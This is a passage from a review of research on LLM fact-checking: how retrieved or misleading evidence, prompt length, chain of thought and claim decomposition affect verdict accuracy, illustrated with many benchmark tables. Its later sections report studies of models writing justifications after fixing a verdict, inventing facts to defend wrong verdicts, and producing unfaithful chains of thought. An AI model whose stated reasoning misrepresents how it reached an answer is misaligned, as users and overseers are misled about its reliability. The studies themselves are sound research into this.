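| False sentence and gold passage | 48.1 | 58.9 | 29.9 | 43.7 |

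Adding random passages to the gold passage lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by only three points on FEVER and five on FM2, and FLAN-T5's by one or two. Without the gold passage, random passages lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on FEVER by more than twenty points, to below FLAN-T5's. ChatGPT could label 82% of those claims correctly from memory, but it apparently stopped relying on its memory when the prompt included passages as evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 lost accuracy in a similar way on AVeriTeC three years later. Guan and colleagues suspect that FLAN-T5 was more robust because its training included many noisy inputs, but they couldn't check this against OpenAI's training data.

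ChatGPT wrote the false evidence by rewriting each true claim as its opposite and paraphrasing each false one, so the evidence always pointed to the wrong verdict. When used as the verifier, ChatGPT followed this evidence less often than FLAN-T5 did, but still followed it most of the time. That is hard to call a reasoning error, because a verifier that labels claims strictly by the evidence it receives should score close to zero on this test.

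Guan and colleagues point out that such sentences don't occur naturally. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) measured how unusual they are in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites, searched Google and Bing for evidence, reranked the results, and paid annotators to judge 5,490 pairs of claim and evidence. About half of the evidence was insufficient or took no clear position. Evidence that contradicted what a model would have answered from memory was rare, whereas artificial datasets consist largely of such conflicts. They also looked for a single property of the evidence text, such as length, that would predict when a model fails to use it, and found only weak correlations.

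Misleading text that people wrote for their own reasons does more harm than random Wikipedia passages. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, took 2,648 PolitiFact claims by American presidential candidates, reduced the ratings to true and false, and collected about 16,000 Reddit posts on the same subjects. They warned the models in the prompts that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. All eight models they tested did worse with retrieved posts than with none. The table gives the accuracy of four of them in per cent.

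| Model | No posts | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Only misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

The losses with retrieved posts range from about one point, which could be chance, to twelve. Only 36% of the claims had at least one post that helped GPT-4 reach the right verdict, so this was a harder test than searching the open web would be.

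The last column probably overstates the harm. Zeng and colleagues counted a post as misleading if GPT-4, given only that post, labelled the claim wrongly. GPT-4 would have got some of those claims wrong without any post. The "no posts" column also covers all 2,648 claims, while the last column covers only the 788 that had a misleading post, which are probably harder than the rest. A fairer baseline would be each model's accuracy on the same 788 claims with no posts. Still, scores well below 50% on a two-label task show that the posts did mislead the models.

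People seem to cope better, though the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from four readers. On 64 of the claims, two volunteers with little knowledge of politics became more accurate after reading the posts, and two experts stayed about as accurate as before.

### Length and the position of the evidence

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested length separately from misleading content. They placed each claim's gold evidence inside unrelated text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The prompts were 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens long, and the evidence appeared at eleven positions from start to end. The only labels were "supports" and "refutes".

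They ran five open models on 4,000 claims from HoVer, 4,000 from FEVEROUS and 907 from ClimateFEVER. The table gives the FEVEROUS accuracies in per cent. The last two columns show the worst and best results across the four lengths.

| Model | Claim only | Gold evidence, no filler | Evidence at the start | Evidence in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 76 | 56–70 | 46–53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62 | 82 | 69–75 | 52–63 |
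| Qwen3 8B | 61 | 81 | 79–80 | 55–69 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 82 | 80–84 | 76–83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 | 82 | 83–84 | 71–83 |

Llama 3.1 8B did no better than guessing when the evidence it needed was in the middle of the prompt. The two larger models scored at most 11 points lower than with gold evidence alone, and at some prompt lengths they scored no lower. Evidence at the end of the prompt generally worked better than evidence in the middle. Researchers had already found this pattern in question answering and named it "lost in the middle".

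Accuracy tended to fall as the prompts grew, but not steadily. Both Qwen3 models were least accurate at 4,096 tokens and partly recovered at 8,192. On HoVer there was little gain to lose, since even gold evidence without filler raised accuracy by only one to ten points.

ClimateFEVER was the most sensitive dataset. With the evidence four fifths of the way through the prompt, all five models did worse than with the claim alone, at every length. The published recall figures imply that about 72% of ClimateFEVER claims share one label. A model that gave every claim the other label would score about 28% on ClimateFEVER and 50% on FEVEROUS, where the labels are balanced. With the evidence at that position, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B each fell to 33% on ClimateFEVER and 53% on FEVEROUS at their worst length. They were probably giving nearly every claim the same label.

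So length alone can hurt a small model badly, and a larger model much less. But text about llamas is easy to recognise as irrelevant, so thirty news reports on the claim's subject may distract a model more.

Kumar and colleagues grouped LIAR-RAW's test claims, whose evidence comes from real reports, by the number of evidence sentences and calculated macro F1 for each group. XLNet, a trained encoder, predicted the verdicts after reading justifications that Llama had written from the evidence.

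| Evidence sentences per claim | Macro F1 on LIAR-RAW |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 2–5 | 0.58 |
| 6–20 | 0.61 |
| 21–50 | 0.48 |
| More than 50 | 0.43 |

On RAWFC, claims with 11 to 20 evidence sentences scored highest, at 0.94, and claims with more than 50 still scored 0.87. The dataset has only 200 test claims, so each group is small and the peak may be due to chance.

Each row of the LIAR-RAW results contains different claims, so the pattern does not establish that limiting the evidence to about twenty sentences would help. People probably argued over the claims with more than fifty sentences of evidence, and those claims might be hard to label however many sentences are provided. To measure the effect of quantity, Kumar and colleagues would have had to test the same claims with different amounts of evidence. The score of 0.48 without any evidence is surprisingly high for six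 labels. In those cases Llama wrote both justifications from its own knowledge, so something other than the reports must have been helping.

### Fewer abstentions and more errors

Irrelevant evidence can also make a model give a verdict when it should give none. In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) prompted two LLMs to write 92 news stories containing deliberate errors, such as a wrong date for a tennis final, and split the stories by hand into single claims. GPT-4o judged the 697 claims from the stories it had written, first from memory and then with the top five Google results for each claim.

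Search cut the share of claims that GPT-4o left without a verdict from 45% to 16%, but raised the share it judged wrongly from 4.7% to 13%. Search affected true and false claims quite differently.

| GPT-4o's answer | True claims, no search | True claims, search | False claims, no search | False claims, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound reasoning | 143 | 111 | 201 | 371 |
| Right verdict, faulty reasoning | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
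| Wrong verdict | 4 | 24 | 29 | 68 |
| No verdict | 18 | 29 | 297 | 83 |

All of the improvement came from false claims. On the 165 true ones, search reduced the number of right verdicts and increased the number of wrong ones sixfold. GPT-4o may have treated a lack of support in the search results as a sign that the claim was false. When Google returned nothing, GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of 114 claims, and 64 of those verdicts were right. But three quarters of the claims in this test were false by design, so guessing "false" was usually right. That guess would be right much less often on a typical mix of news.

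Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 10 to empty ones and 27 to faulty reasoning. Overall, search added 144 right verdicts and 59 wrong ones. The gain outweighs the added errors in a tool that helps a journalist decide where to look, but not in one that publishes its verdicts. Scores on a benchmark without a label for insufficient evidence, such as LIAR-RAW, can't reflect the difference between these two uses.

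*InteGround* (2025) reports that LLM verifiers often treat incomplete evidence as full support for a claim and fill the gap from their own knowledge. Repeated evidence did them little harm. Adding the judgement of a model trained for natural language inference (deciding whether one text follows from another) made the LLMs better at noticing gaps but worse at recognising complete evidence.

### Filtering and choosing sentences

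The simplest fix is to remove bad evidence before the model reads it. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) does this with a reranker. Its system splits a claim into single facts, searches for each one, and reorders the results with a model trained on examples that an LLM had labelled helpful or unhelpful. But Hagström and colleagues used a commercial reranker, and half of their evidence was still inconclusive.

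Zeng and colleagues tested a published filtering method called Corrective RAG on their Reddit posts. A small model scores each document for relevance, and if its confidence is low, the system searches the web for more. Llama 2's score fell from 50.6% without any posts to 37.2% with Corrective RAG. The web search ran for 70% of the claims and mostly returned general pages, such as Wikipedia articles, with little information about the claim. The system added these pages to posts whose relevance was already in doubt. Zeng and colleagues also counted any answer outside the permitted labels as wrong, which may explain part of the drop.

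Choosing individual sentences has better support. The L-Defense system of Wang and colleagues gives every sentence two scores, one for "false" and one for "true":

score for a label = weight of the sentence × probability that it points to that label

For each label, the weights of all the sentences add up to 1, so an uninformative sentence can get a low score for both labels. Adding up the scores gives the claim a total for "false" and a total for "true". Training pushes these totals towards 1 and 0 for a false claim, 0 and 1 for a true one, and 0.5 each for a half-true one. The system then passes the top ten sentences for each label to the LLM that writes the arguments.

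On RAWFC, the LLaMA 2 version had a macro F1 of 60.1% with these sentences, 56.4% with random ones and 52.5% with none, which is about 120, 113 and 105 correct claims out of 200. The lead over no evidence is fairly convincing, but a difference of seven claims is too small to show that careful selection beats random selection.

Sentences can also lose meaning when a system takes them out of their paragraphs. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, built CONFACT, a set of 611 claims for which Google returned both supporting and refuting pages. On the 287 claims where human annotators confirmed the conflict, giving models five sentences instead of five paragraphs lowered Llama 3.1's macro F1 from 66.5% to 57.5% and Qwen-2's from 68.1% to 62.3%. Lost context is only part of the explanation, because five sentences contain less information than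 five paragraphs. Doubling the number of paragraphs to ten lowered Llama's score by about a point and raised Qwen's by about two.

A list of the most relevant sentences often repeats the same point. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) proposes choosing each sentence based on those already chosen, which places complementary evidence earlier in the list. In a user study, people given ranked evidence read fewer sentences and judged claims more accurately than people given a standard selection. An LLM that reads everything in its prompt might not benefit in the same way.

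### Sorting the evidence by side

Other methods try to keep either supporting or refuting evidence from dominating. *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) describes a system that searches several sources for both the claim and its negation, which should find refutations that a search for the claim alone would miss. The system then removes the overlap between the two sets of results and keeps the sentences closest to the claim. Taken literally, the paper's formula drops any sentence that both searches found, even though it could easily be the most relevant one.

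Kumar and colleagues sort the evidence after retrieving it, by having an LLM write one justification for each side. To test whether this helps a prompted model, they compared the macro F1 of three inputs on RAWFC: the evidence sentences, the LLM's own summary of the claim and evidence, and the two justifications.

| Prompted LLM | Evidence sentences | One summary | Two justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
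| Mistral | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Llama | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Gemma | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Qwen | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Falcon | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.37 |

Sorting lowered every model's score by 10 to 19 points, and it also lowered every score on LIAR-RAW. A summary helped three of the five models on RAWFC. Trained classifiers, by contrast, improved greatly with the same justifications.

The method may hurt prompted models because it always produces a case for both sides. If no sentence refutes the claim, the LLM writes a refutation from its own knowledge. The model that gives the verdict then receives two arguments of similar length, with no indication that twenty sentences supported one and none supported the other. RAFTS also relies on arguments for both sides and scores well, but the labelled claims in its prompt could teach the model how to weigh them.

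### Weighing the source

When pages contradict each other, a human fact-checker asks who published them. One claim of the kind CONFACT covers is that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. A search returned a report from Iran's Mehr News Agency supporting the claim and one from the BBC refuting it.

Ge and colleagues took ratings of news sources from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and tried using them at three stages. They dropped pages from unreliable sources before ranking, or added credibility to the ranking score,

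score = relevance + β × credibility

or left the ranking alone and put a note about the source next to each paragraph in the prompt. The table gives macro F1 in per cent on all 611 claims.

| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| Drop unreliable sources | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Add credibility to the ranking score | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Put a note beside each paragraph | 68.0 | 73.1 |

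Only the notes helped, and their gains of about two points are small for a test of 611 claims, but accuracy also rose for all three models tested, including Qwen-2. Ge and colleagues report a ten-point gain in Llama's F1, but their results show at most about three points over the same prompt without notes. Using credibility probably made the ranking worse because a reliable newspaper's page may not mention the claim, while an unreliable page may contain the detail that disproves the rumour.

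Letting each paragraph vote had the lowest macro F1 of the methods, about 46%. Its accuracy was close to 80% because four fifths of the claims were false and the vote almost always came out as "no". GPT-4o had no clear advantage over the open models on these claims. Four language researchers who judged a small sample got about half of the claims right, with or without notes on the sources, and often answered "unsure".

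## Errors in the generated reasoning

A model can have the right pages in its prompt and still make errors in the reasoning it writes before its verdict. Zhang and Gao name two such errors, fact hallucination and thought omission, and the chain of thought they printed for the Trump claim contains both. The model invented presidential speeches and did not check the nuclear half of the claim.

A reader can look up an invented statement, but an omission is harder to notice because every sentence in the reasoning may be true. If the model had written only that Trump told an Iowa audience he loved war "in a certain way", a reader would have needed to know about the Fox News interview to notice the omission.

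### Chain of thought against a direct answer

Chains of thought had improved LLMs' results on arithmetic and commonsense questions, so Zhang and Gao expected them to help with fact verification too. They gave GPT-3.5 the same four example claims, once with only the labels and once with a short explanation before each label. Adding the explanations lowered F1 from 48.5 to 44.4 on RAWFC and from 27.0 to 23.7 on LIAR-RAW.

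The table also includes three methods that use Google. One searches for the whole claim before the chain of thought begins. In ReAct, the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action, such as a search. The third, HiSS, is Zhang and Gao's own method. The F1 scores are calculated from averaged precision and averaged recall.

| Prompt | RAWFC, averaged recall | RAWFC, F1 | LIAR-RAW, averaged recall | LIAR-RAW, F1 |
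|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 48.5 | 48.5 | 25.1 | 27.0 |
| Chain of thought | 46.6 | 44.4 | 24.2 | 23.7 |
| Chain of thought after one search | 51.4 | 49.2 | 23.6 | 25.4 |
| ReAct | 48.5 | 49.8 | 29.0 | 31.0 |
| HiSS | 54.4 | 53.9 | 31.3 | 37.5 |

Chain of thought does less harm than the F1 scores suggest. On RAWFC, the averaged recall corresponds to about 97 correct claims out of 200 for the direct answer and 93 for chain of thought, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On LIAR-RAW, the gap in recall is under one point. The published precision and recall there give an F1 of 23.4, so the published 23.7 may be a typing error. It is safer to conclude that writing out the reasoning did not improve the results.

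The example explanations may have encouraged GPT-3.5 to invent facts. One of them supports its label with a statement that a Navy spokesperson gave PolitiFact when a journalist asked for it. GPT-3.5 had no source to ask, so to explain a new claim in the same style, it had to remember such a fact or make one up. Zhang and Gao didn't test this, but they could have by using examples that admit to not knowing something.

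The comparison would be hard to repeat on current models. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 36 models with two kinds of direct answer. They either asked for the answer alone or began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words. With its reasoning mode off, the most accurate model gained 2.7 points from chain of thought over the first kind of answer and 16.0 over the second, presumably because it still reasoned a little when asked for the answer alone. Flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, so the measured benefit depends on how researchers construct the direct answer.

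### How HiSS questions a claim

HiSS, short for hierarchical step-by-step prompting, tries to prevent omissions by splitting the claim and to prevent hallucinations by searching. It works as follows.

1. The prompt contains four worked examples of the whole procedure, followed by the new claim. The model splits the claim into as many subclaims as it considers necessary.
2. The model writes a question about the first subclaim. The program then pauses it and inserts an instruction to answer "yes" or "no" to whether it is confident of the answer.
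3. After a "yes", the model answers from memory. After a "no", the program sends the question to Google, drops results whose web address contains terms such as "fact check", and adds the top remaining snippet to the prompt for the model to use.
4. The model writes its next question in light of the answers so far. When it has no more questions, it moves on to the next subclaim.
5. After the last subclaim, the model chooses a label from the dataset's list.

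LIAR-RAW includes the claim that 57% of federal spending goes to the military and just 1% to food and agriculture, including food stamps. PolitiFact rated it false. With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-3.5 attributed the same two percentages to the Congressional Budget Office and used them as evidence to label the claim true.

With HiSS, the model split the claim into two parts. It was confident about military spending and answered that about one-sixth of the budget goes to national defence. It was not confident about food, and the search returned a snippet putting the Department of Agriculture's nutrition programmes at about 5% of federal spending. These figures did not support either part of the claim, and the model labelled it false.

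ReAct also gave the right verdict on this claim, but its reasoning did not support the verdict. Its search for "federal spending breakdown" returned a sentence that compared total spending with the size of the economy and had nothing to do with the military or food. The model still wrote that the result contradicted the claim.

To see which parts of HiSS matter, Zhang and Gao removed or changed them one at a time on RAWFC.

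| Version of HiSS | F1 reported for the ablation |
|---|---|
| Complete | 54.4 |
| Without splitting the claim | 1.5 lower |
| Without probing questions | 2.9 lower |
| Without search | 49.8 |
| With a search for every question | 1.0 higher |

The ablation's figure for the complete method matches its recall in the main results (54.4) rather than its F1 (53.9). Zhang and Gao may have copied the recall by mistake, or the whole ablation may report recall. If it does, splitting the claim added three correct claims out of 200, the probing questions six and the search nine. Only the gain from the search is close to what a test set of this size could detect.

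Even without search, HiSS scored at least three points above the plain chain of thought and about one point above the direct answer. So the questions seem to have recovered the points lost with the chain of thought, and the search supplied most of the further gain.

The model wrote 934 questions for the 200 claims and was confident about 690 of them, so it searched only 244 times. Searching for the other 690 as well added just one point, and Zhang and Gao conclude that the model judges its own confidence fairly well. The small gain could also mean that a single Google snippet rarely corrects a wrong answer. Grading the confident answers individually would have distinguished the two explanations, but Zhang and Gao report only the final verdicts. In the experiments by Usmanova and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 often got a claim wrong without asking for a second search, which is a reason to be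 careful about relying on a model's confidence.

### Where the remaining errors come from

Zhang and Gao examined 40 wrong answers on RAWFC from each of three methods and counted how many contained an invented fact or an omission. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Method | Fact hallucination | Thought omission | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 17 (43%) | 24 (60%) | 24 to 40 |
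| ReAct | 11 (28%) | 21 (53%) | 21 to 32 |
| HiSS | 2 (5%) | 5 (13%) | 5 to 7 |

ReAct, which can search, produced fewer hallucinations than plain chain of thought but almost as many omissions. A search engine can supply a missing fact, but it can't identify which part of the claim the model left unchecked. HiSS greatly reduced both types of error.

These percentages are shares of wrong answers, so they don't measure how often each method hallucinates overall, but they do allow a rough estimate. The chain of thought got about 107 of the 200 claims wrong and HiSS about 91. If the samples are representative, at least 64 of the chain of thought's wrong answers contained one of the two errors, compared with at most 16 for HiSS. HiSS got only about 16 more claims right, so it must have given more wrong answers with neither error, at least 75 compared with at most 43 for the chain of thought.

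So for many claims, HiSS corrected the reasoning and still ended with the wrong label. This estimate relies on small samples, and Zhang and Gao don't report who classified the errors or whether a second person agreed. But at least 33 of the 40 HiSS errors were classed as neither hallucination nor omission, so neither can be the main reason HiSS still gets almost half of RAWFC wrong.

Three judges rated HiSS's explanations about as highly as the journalists' own justifications for covering the important points. On a scale from 1 to 3, across 34 claims, HiSS scored 2.63, the journalists 2.65 and CofCED 1.99. The judges often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.30 and 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the ratings suggest that a thorough explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

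Zhang and Gao don't classify the remaining errors. Some probably come from misreading a snippet, or from choosing the wrong label after a sound analysis, as GPT-3.5 did with the N95 claim. *Peerify* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for a related task, checking what peer reviewers write about a paper against the paper itself. On the part of the dataset with the most reliable labels, the verifier made 150 errors. In 54 of them, the search missed the supporting passage. In 83, the model had the right passage but didn't label the claim as supported, because the passage didn't repeat some small detail, such as an exact count, word for word. The remaining 13 errors were of other kinds.

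### Losing the thread of a claim

Splitting a claim into subclaims can introduce errors. In their paper on G-Defense, Wang and colleagues object that methods like HiSS check subclaims independently and then add up the results. Their example is a rumour that the release of nuclear-contaminated water makes salt unsafe. Whether sea salt production suffers depends on whether the contaminated water spreads and whether the radioactive substances persist, so these questions can't be answered independently.

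The Trump ad shows the same problem more clearly. Both quotations are genuine, so someone who checked them separately might accept both, but the ad misleads by joining them. HiSS partly guards against this by keeping earlier answers in the prompt and encouraging questions about context, but it has no step for checking how the subclaims fit together.

*Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham et al., 2025) examines claims about numbers and dates and reports that models made errors even when the evidence was relevant. For example, one claim said that money sent home by Kenyans abroad had reached a record of more than 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source confirmed the figure in shillings, and another gave 3,718 million US dollars, which is about the same amount. The model labelled the claim "conflicting" because it thought the two figures disagreed. Chungkham and colleagues call this reasoning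 drift, in which the model abandons a correct line of reasoning after misinterpreting some of the evidence. They found it in about 34% of 100 sampled claims. GPT-4o mini made the initial judgements, which were right only 69% of the time, and two volunteers corrected them.

Chungkham and colleagues also found that splitting claims into yes/no questions didn't help. With one way of combining several attempts, macro F1 fell from 53.2% to 51.8%, and with another it barely changed. Some of the questions concerned side issues and led to faulty reasoning. Splitting had improved Zhang and Gao's HiSS by 1.5 points, so the two results conflict, but both effects are small. Chungkham and colleagues used 2,495 test claims and Zhang and Gao used 200, so the former result is more reliable, at least for numerical claims.

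To counter drift, Chungkham and colleagues have the LLM try each claim ten times and a second model choose one of the attempts. A majority vote doesn't work well because drift can affect most attempts. The second model is a three-billion-parameter Llama, which they trained on attempts marked by whether the verdict matched the fact-checker's. On a claim about the 1956 Republican platform, nine of the ten attempts ended in the verdict "conflicting" because one source quoted the 1928 platform, but the second model chose the correct attempt.

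| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, macro F1 | GPT-4o mini, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| Majority of ten attempts | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Trained model chooses among ten attempts | 53.2 | 49.2 |
| The same, with ten attempts only for complex claims | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Perfect choice among ten attempts | 72.9 | 66.0 |

Chungkham and colleagues take the last row as a sign that LLMs can often produce the right reasoning. That is too generous, because the row measures only whether the verdicts are right, and ten random guesses among three labels would include the right one 98% of the time.

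It's also unclear whether the trained model recognises sound reasoning or has learned to favour certain labels. With GPT-4o mini, its choices among ten attempts raised the F1 on false claims from 63% to 75% but lowered it on true claims from 41% to 26%. A model that had only learned to spot good arguments probably wouldn't have lowered the F1 on true claims so much.

### Over-verification

Newer models reason at much greater length, which should reduce omissions, but checking more details also gives them more chances to find something suspicious. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) call this over-verification in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*. They asked several open LLMs, including OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, to label claims and news articles as real or fake without using search. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a chain-of-thought prompt, and the last row is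 calculated from the number of real items in each dataset.

| Model | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ | MultiDis | EUDisinfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.1 | 57.1 | 65.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 87.0 | 86.6 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.7 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.2 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 78.9 |
| Always "real" | 50.0 | 66.7 | 73.9 | 67.1 |

On three of the four datasets, gpt-oss-120b did worse than a program that labels every item real. Its published accuracy and F1 scores on PolitiFact++ imply that it caught about 83 of the 97 fake items but accepted only about 83 of the 194 real ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted about 192 of the real items but caught only about 67 of the fake ones. A newsroom that wanted to miss as few false stories as possible might prefer gpt-oss-120b, though more than half of the model's warnings would be false alarms.

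Wang, Miao and colleagues explain the tendency by the number of checks. Reasoning models produce more verification steps, and if any one step finds a problem, the model tends to answer "fake". A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each check wrongly raises a doubt about a true claim 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false doubt after n checks is

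1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 23% for five checks and 64% for twenty.

One example is a genuine news article about coral bleaching. Llama 3.1 70B classified it as real in 534 tokens, on the grounds that it quoted named experts and contained no contradictions. In 1,048 tokens, gpt-oss-120b classified it as probably fake, on the grounds that a figure of 99.7% seemed extreme, "very very severe" was informal, and one sentence mixed topics. None of these objections is evidence of a false claim. A search might have settled whether the figure was correct, but the models had no search engine.

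The number of steps is probably only part of the cause, since gpt-oss-120b differs from the other models in much more than how long it reasons. The prompt also matters. When Wang, Miao and colleagues used a prompt that first asks which persuasion techniques the text uses, the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b rose from 57% to 69% on PolitiFact++ and from 66% to 85% on MultiDis. This suggests that the model's tendency to over-check is not fixed.

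To find out which steps are useful, they removed each one in turn and measured how the probability of the verdict changed:

contribution of a step = log P(verdict with all steps) − log P(verdict without that step)

A positive value means the step made the verdict more likely. Even in reasoning that led to the right verdict, about 43% of the steps had a negative value. In nearly half of the reasoning texts by gpt-oss-120b, no step helped. However, the probabilities came from a much smaller model that read the reasoning, and the measure undervalues repeated points. If two steps make the same good argument, removing either one changes little, so both appear useless.

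The tendency can also spread through training data. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on reasoning written by gpt-oss-120b, it scored 57% on PolitiFact++, compared with 83% after training on reasoning by Qwen3-32B. In both cases, they kept only reasoning that ended in the right verdict. This filter may have made the problem worse, because if a model is right mainly about fake claims, most of the examples that remain for training will be fake claims.

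The best result, 87%, came from selecting reasoning whose steps contributed most to the verdict. But the resulting model's reasoning isn't always reliable. It correctly labelled the coral article as real, reasoning that its figures matched statistics from 2016 and 2017. The article is about a later event and mentions 2017 only as the previous record, so those statistics can't confirm it.

*ThinknCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small, one-billion-parameter model that checks claims against a supplied document. The model was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. Models of this kind often accept a claim after short reasoning because it shares words with the document, and reject it after long reasoning because one part lacks explicit support. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) calls the second error overcautiousness, which it defines as rejecting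 a claim even though the document supports most of its parts. The pattern doesn't prove that length causes the errors, because hard claims may lead to longer reasoning.

Reasoning can also push a model towards accepting false claims. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on questions that presupposed a claim with varying strength. Models with reasoning were 2 to 11% more accurate on average than those without it, but they left 37 to 70% of false claims unchallenged when the presupposition was strongest. In their reasoning, they tended to recall arguments that supported the claim. In a manual review of 240 responses that supported false claims, 57% had expressed some doubt in the reasoning. One of the two models reviewed was gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of gpt-oss-120b. Long reasoning doesn't seem to favour "fake" in general, and the wording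 of the request seems to strongly affect the direction of the error.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A verdict can be right even if the reasoning behind it isn't. *Veri-R1* measured this for GPT-4o with the search-and-cite test it also used for its small trained models. The table gives the results as percentages of claims.

| Dataset | Label right | Label right and all gold evidence cited | Label right and only gold evidence cited |
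|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 65.0 | 40.7 | 26.6 |
| EX-FEVER | 54.8 | 26.5 | 24.7 |
| FEVER | 74.3 | 60.4 | 41.1 |
| SciFact | 75.0 | 54.4 | 38.3 |
| HoVer | 73.6 | 61.9 | 59.3 |

On EX-FEVER, GPT-4o missed some of the gold evidence for more than half of the claims it labelled correctly. Some of these verdicts were probably lucky guesses or came from memory. In other cases, the model may have found an equally good passage that the annotators hadn't marked. Both count as failures on this test.

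Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) allowed for valid alternatives in *Beyond Verdicts*. They used 84 false health claims that each cite and misrepresent a real study, along with experts' explanations of what is wrong. They ran GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B on these claims and split each explanation into paths that each lead from the study's findings to a particular fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. They then compared the models' paths with the experts'.

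| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called incorrect, from memory | 84.9% | 76.6% | 82.1% |
| Called incorrect, with the full study and a short prompt | 32.5% | 19.8% | 39.7% |
| Called incorrect, with the full study and a detailed prompt | 74.6% | 44.6% | 73.4% |
| Paths that match an expert's | 19.0% | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Paths that match or are a valid alternative | 81.7% | 86.9% | 80.3% |
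| Paths with a statement the study doesn't support | 6.3% | 6.0% | 8.7% |

All three models rejected fewer of the false claims when given the study than when they relied on memory. Since every claim in the set is false, the test can't detect over-verification, and a model that always answered "incorrect" would have scored 100%.

When the models reached the right verdict, their reasons usually differed from the experts' but were mostly acceptable. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the fewest claims but had the highest share of acceptable reasoning paths, so good reasoning and good verdicts don't necessarily go together. The last three rows cover only explanations that ended in the right verdict, so they don't show how often the models invented facts when they reached a wrong one.

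The low share of unsupported statements also depends on one person's judgement. An automatic check flagged 18% of GPT-5's paths, 19% of Claude's and 40% of Qwen's. One of the researchers then re-examined the flagged paths, knowing which model had written each, and cleared most of them. The check's questions were often too general, so many of these paths were probably cleared correctly, but a second, blinded reader would make the result more convincing.

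A model may also produce a verdict first and then write reasons for it. Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, tested this with LLaDA, a diffusion language model. Most LLMs write from left to right, but LLaDA starts with a blank text and can fill in words at any position, so a researcher can fix the verdict and have the model write the justification around it. The test used claims from AVeriTeC with the annotators' evidence, and only two labels, supported and refuted.

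Devasier forced the model to justify wrong verdicts. In 44% of cases, its justification supported the right verdict instead. In the other 56%, it defended the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic (37% of all cases) or facts absent from the evidence (13%). For example, one claim correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett joined the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020. The evidence confirmed her appointment but gave no date. To defend the verdict "refuted", the model wrote that the Senate had confirmed her on 26 September.

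He then gave the model these justifications, with telltale words such as "true" and "false" hidden, and asked for a verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when it read the annotators' justifications. So an invented fact can lead to a wrong verdict as well as result from one.

LLaDA's accuracy was 86.2% when its verdict was not delayed, but fell to 71.9% when it had to write 90% of its justification first. Always answering "refuted" would have scored about 71%. In many cases the model had already reached the right verdict and then changed it. The justifications were only about 48 tokens long, and the result may not apply to models that write from left to right. In the same study, the order of verdict and justification changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B by less than three points, though Qwen3-8B had its thinking mode on and could reason before writing either.

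Some evidence suggests that ordinary LLMs also rationalise. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the internal activations of small models to push them towards "yes". Asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, one model switched to the wrong answer and supported it with the false premise that he is a basketball player. The speeches that GPT-3.5 invented for Trump could have arisen in the same way, with the label "true" already likely before the reasoning began, but nobody has examined that model's activations.

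Without such interference, the problem seems to be less common. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning on naturally worded questions but describes it as rare. It recommends using a chain of thought to identify unreliable answers, not to certify correct ones. A fact-checker therefore has good reason to reject a verdict if the reasoning contains an invented source, but reasoning without visible errors only weakly supports the verdict.

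### Invented facts in newer models

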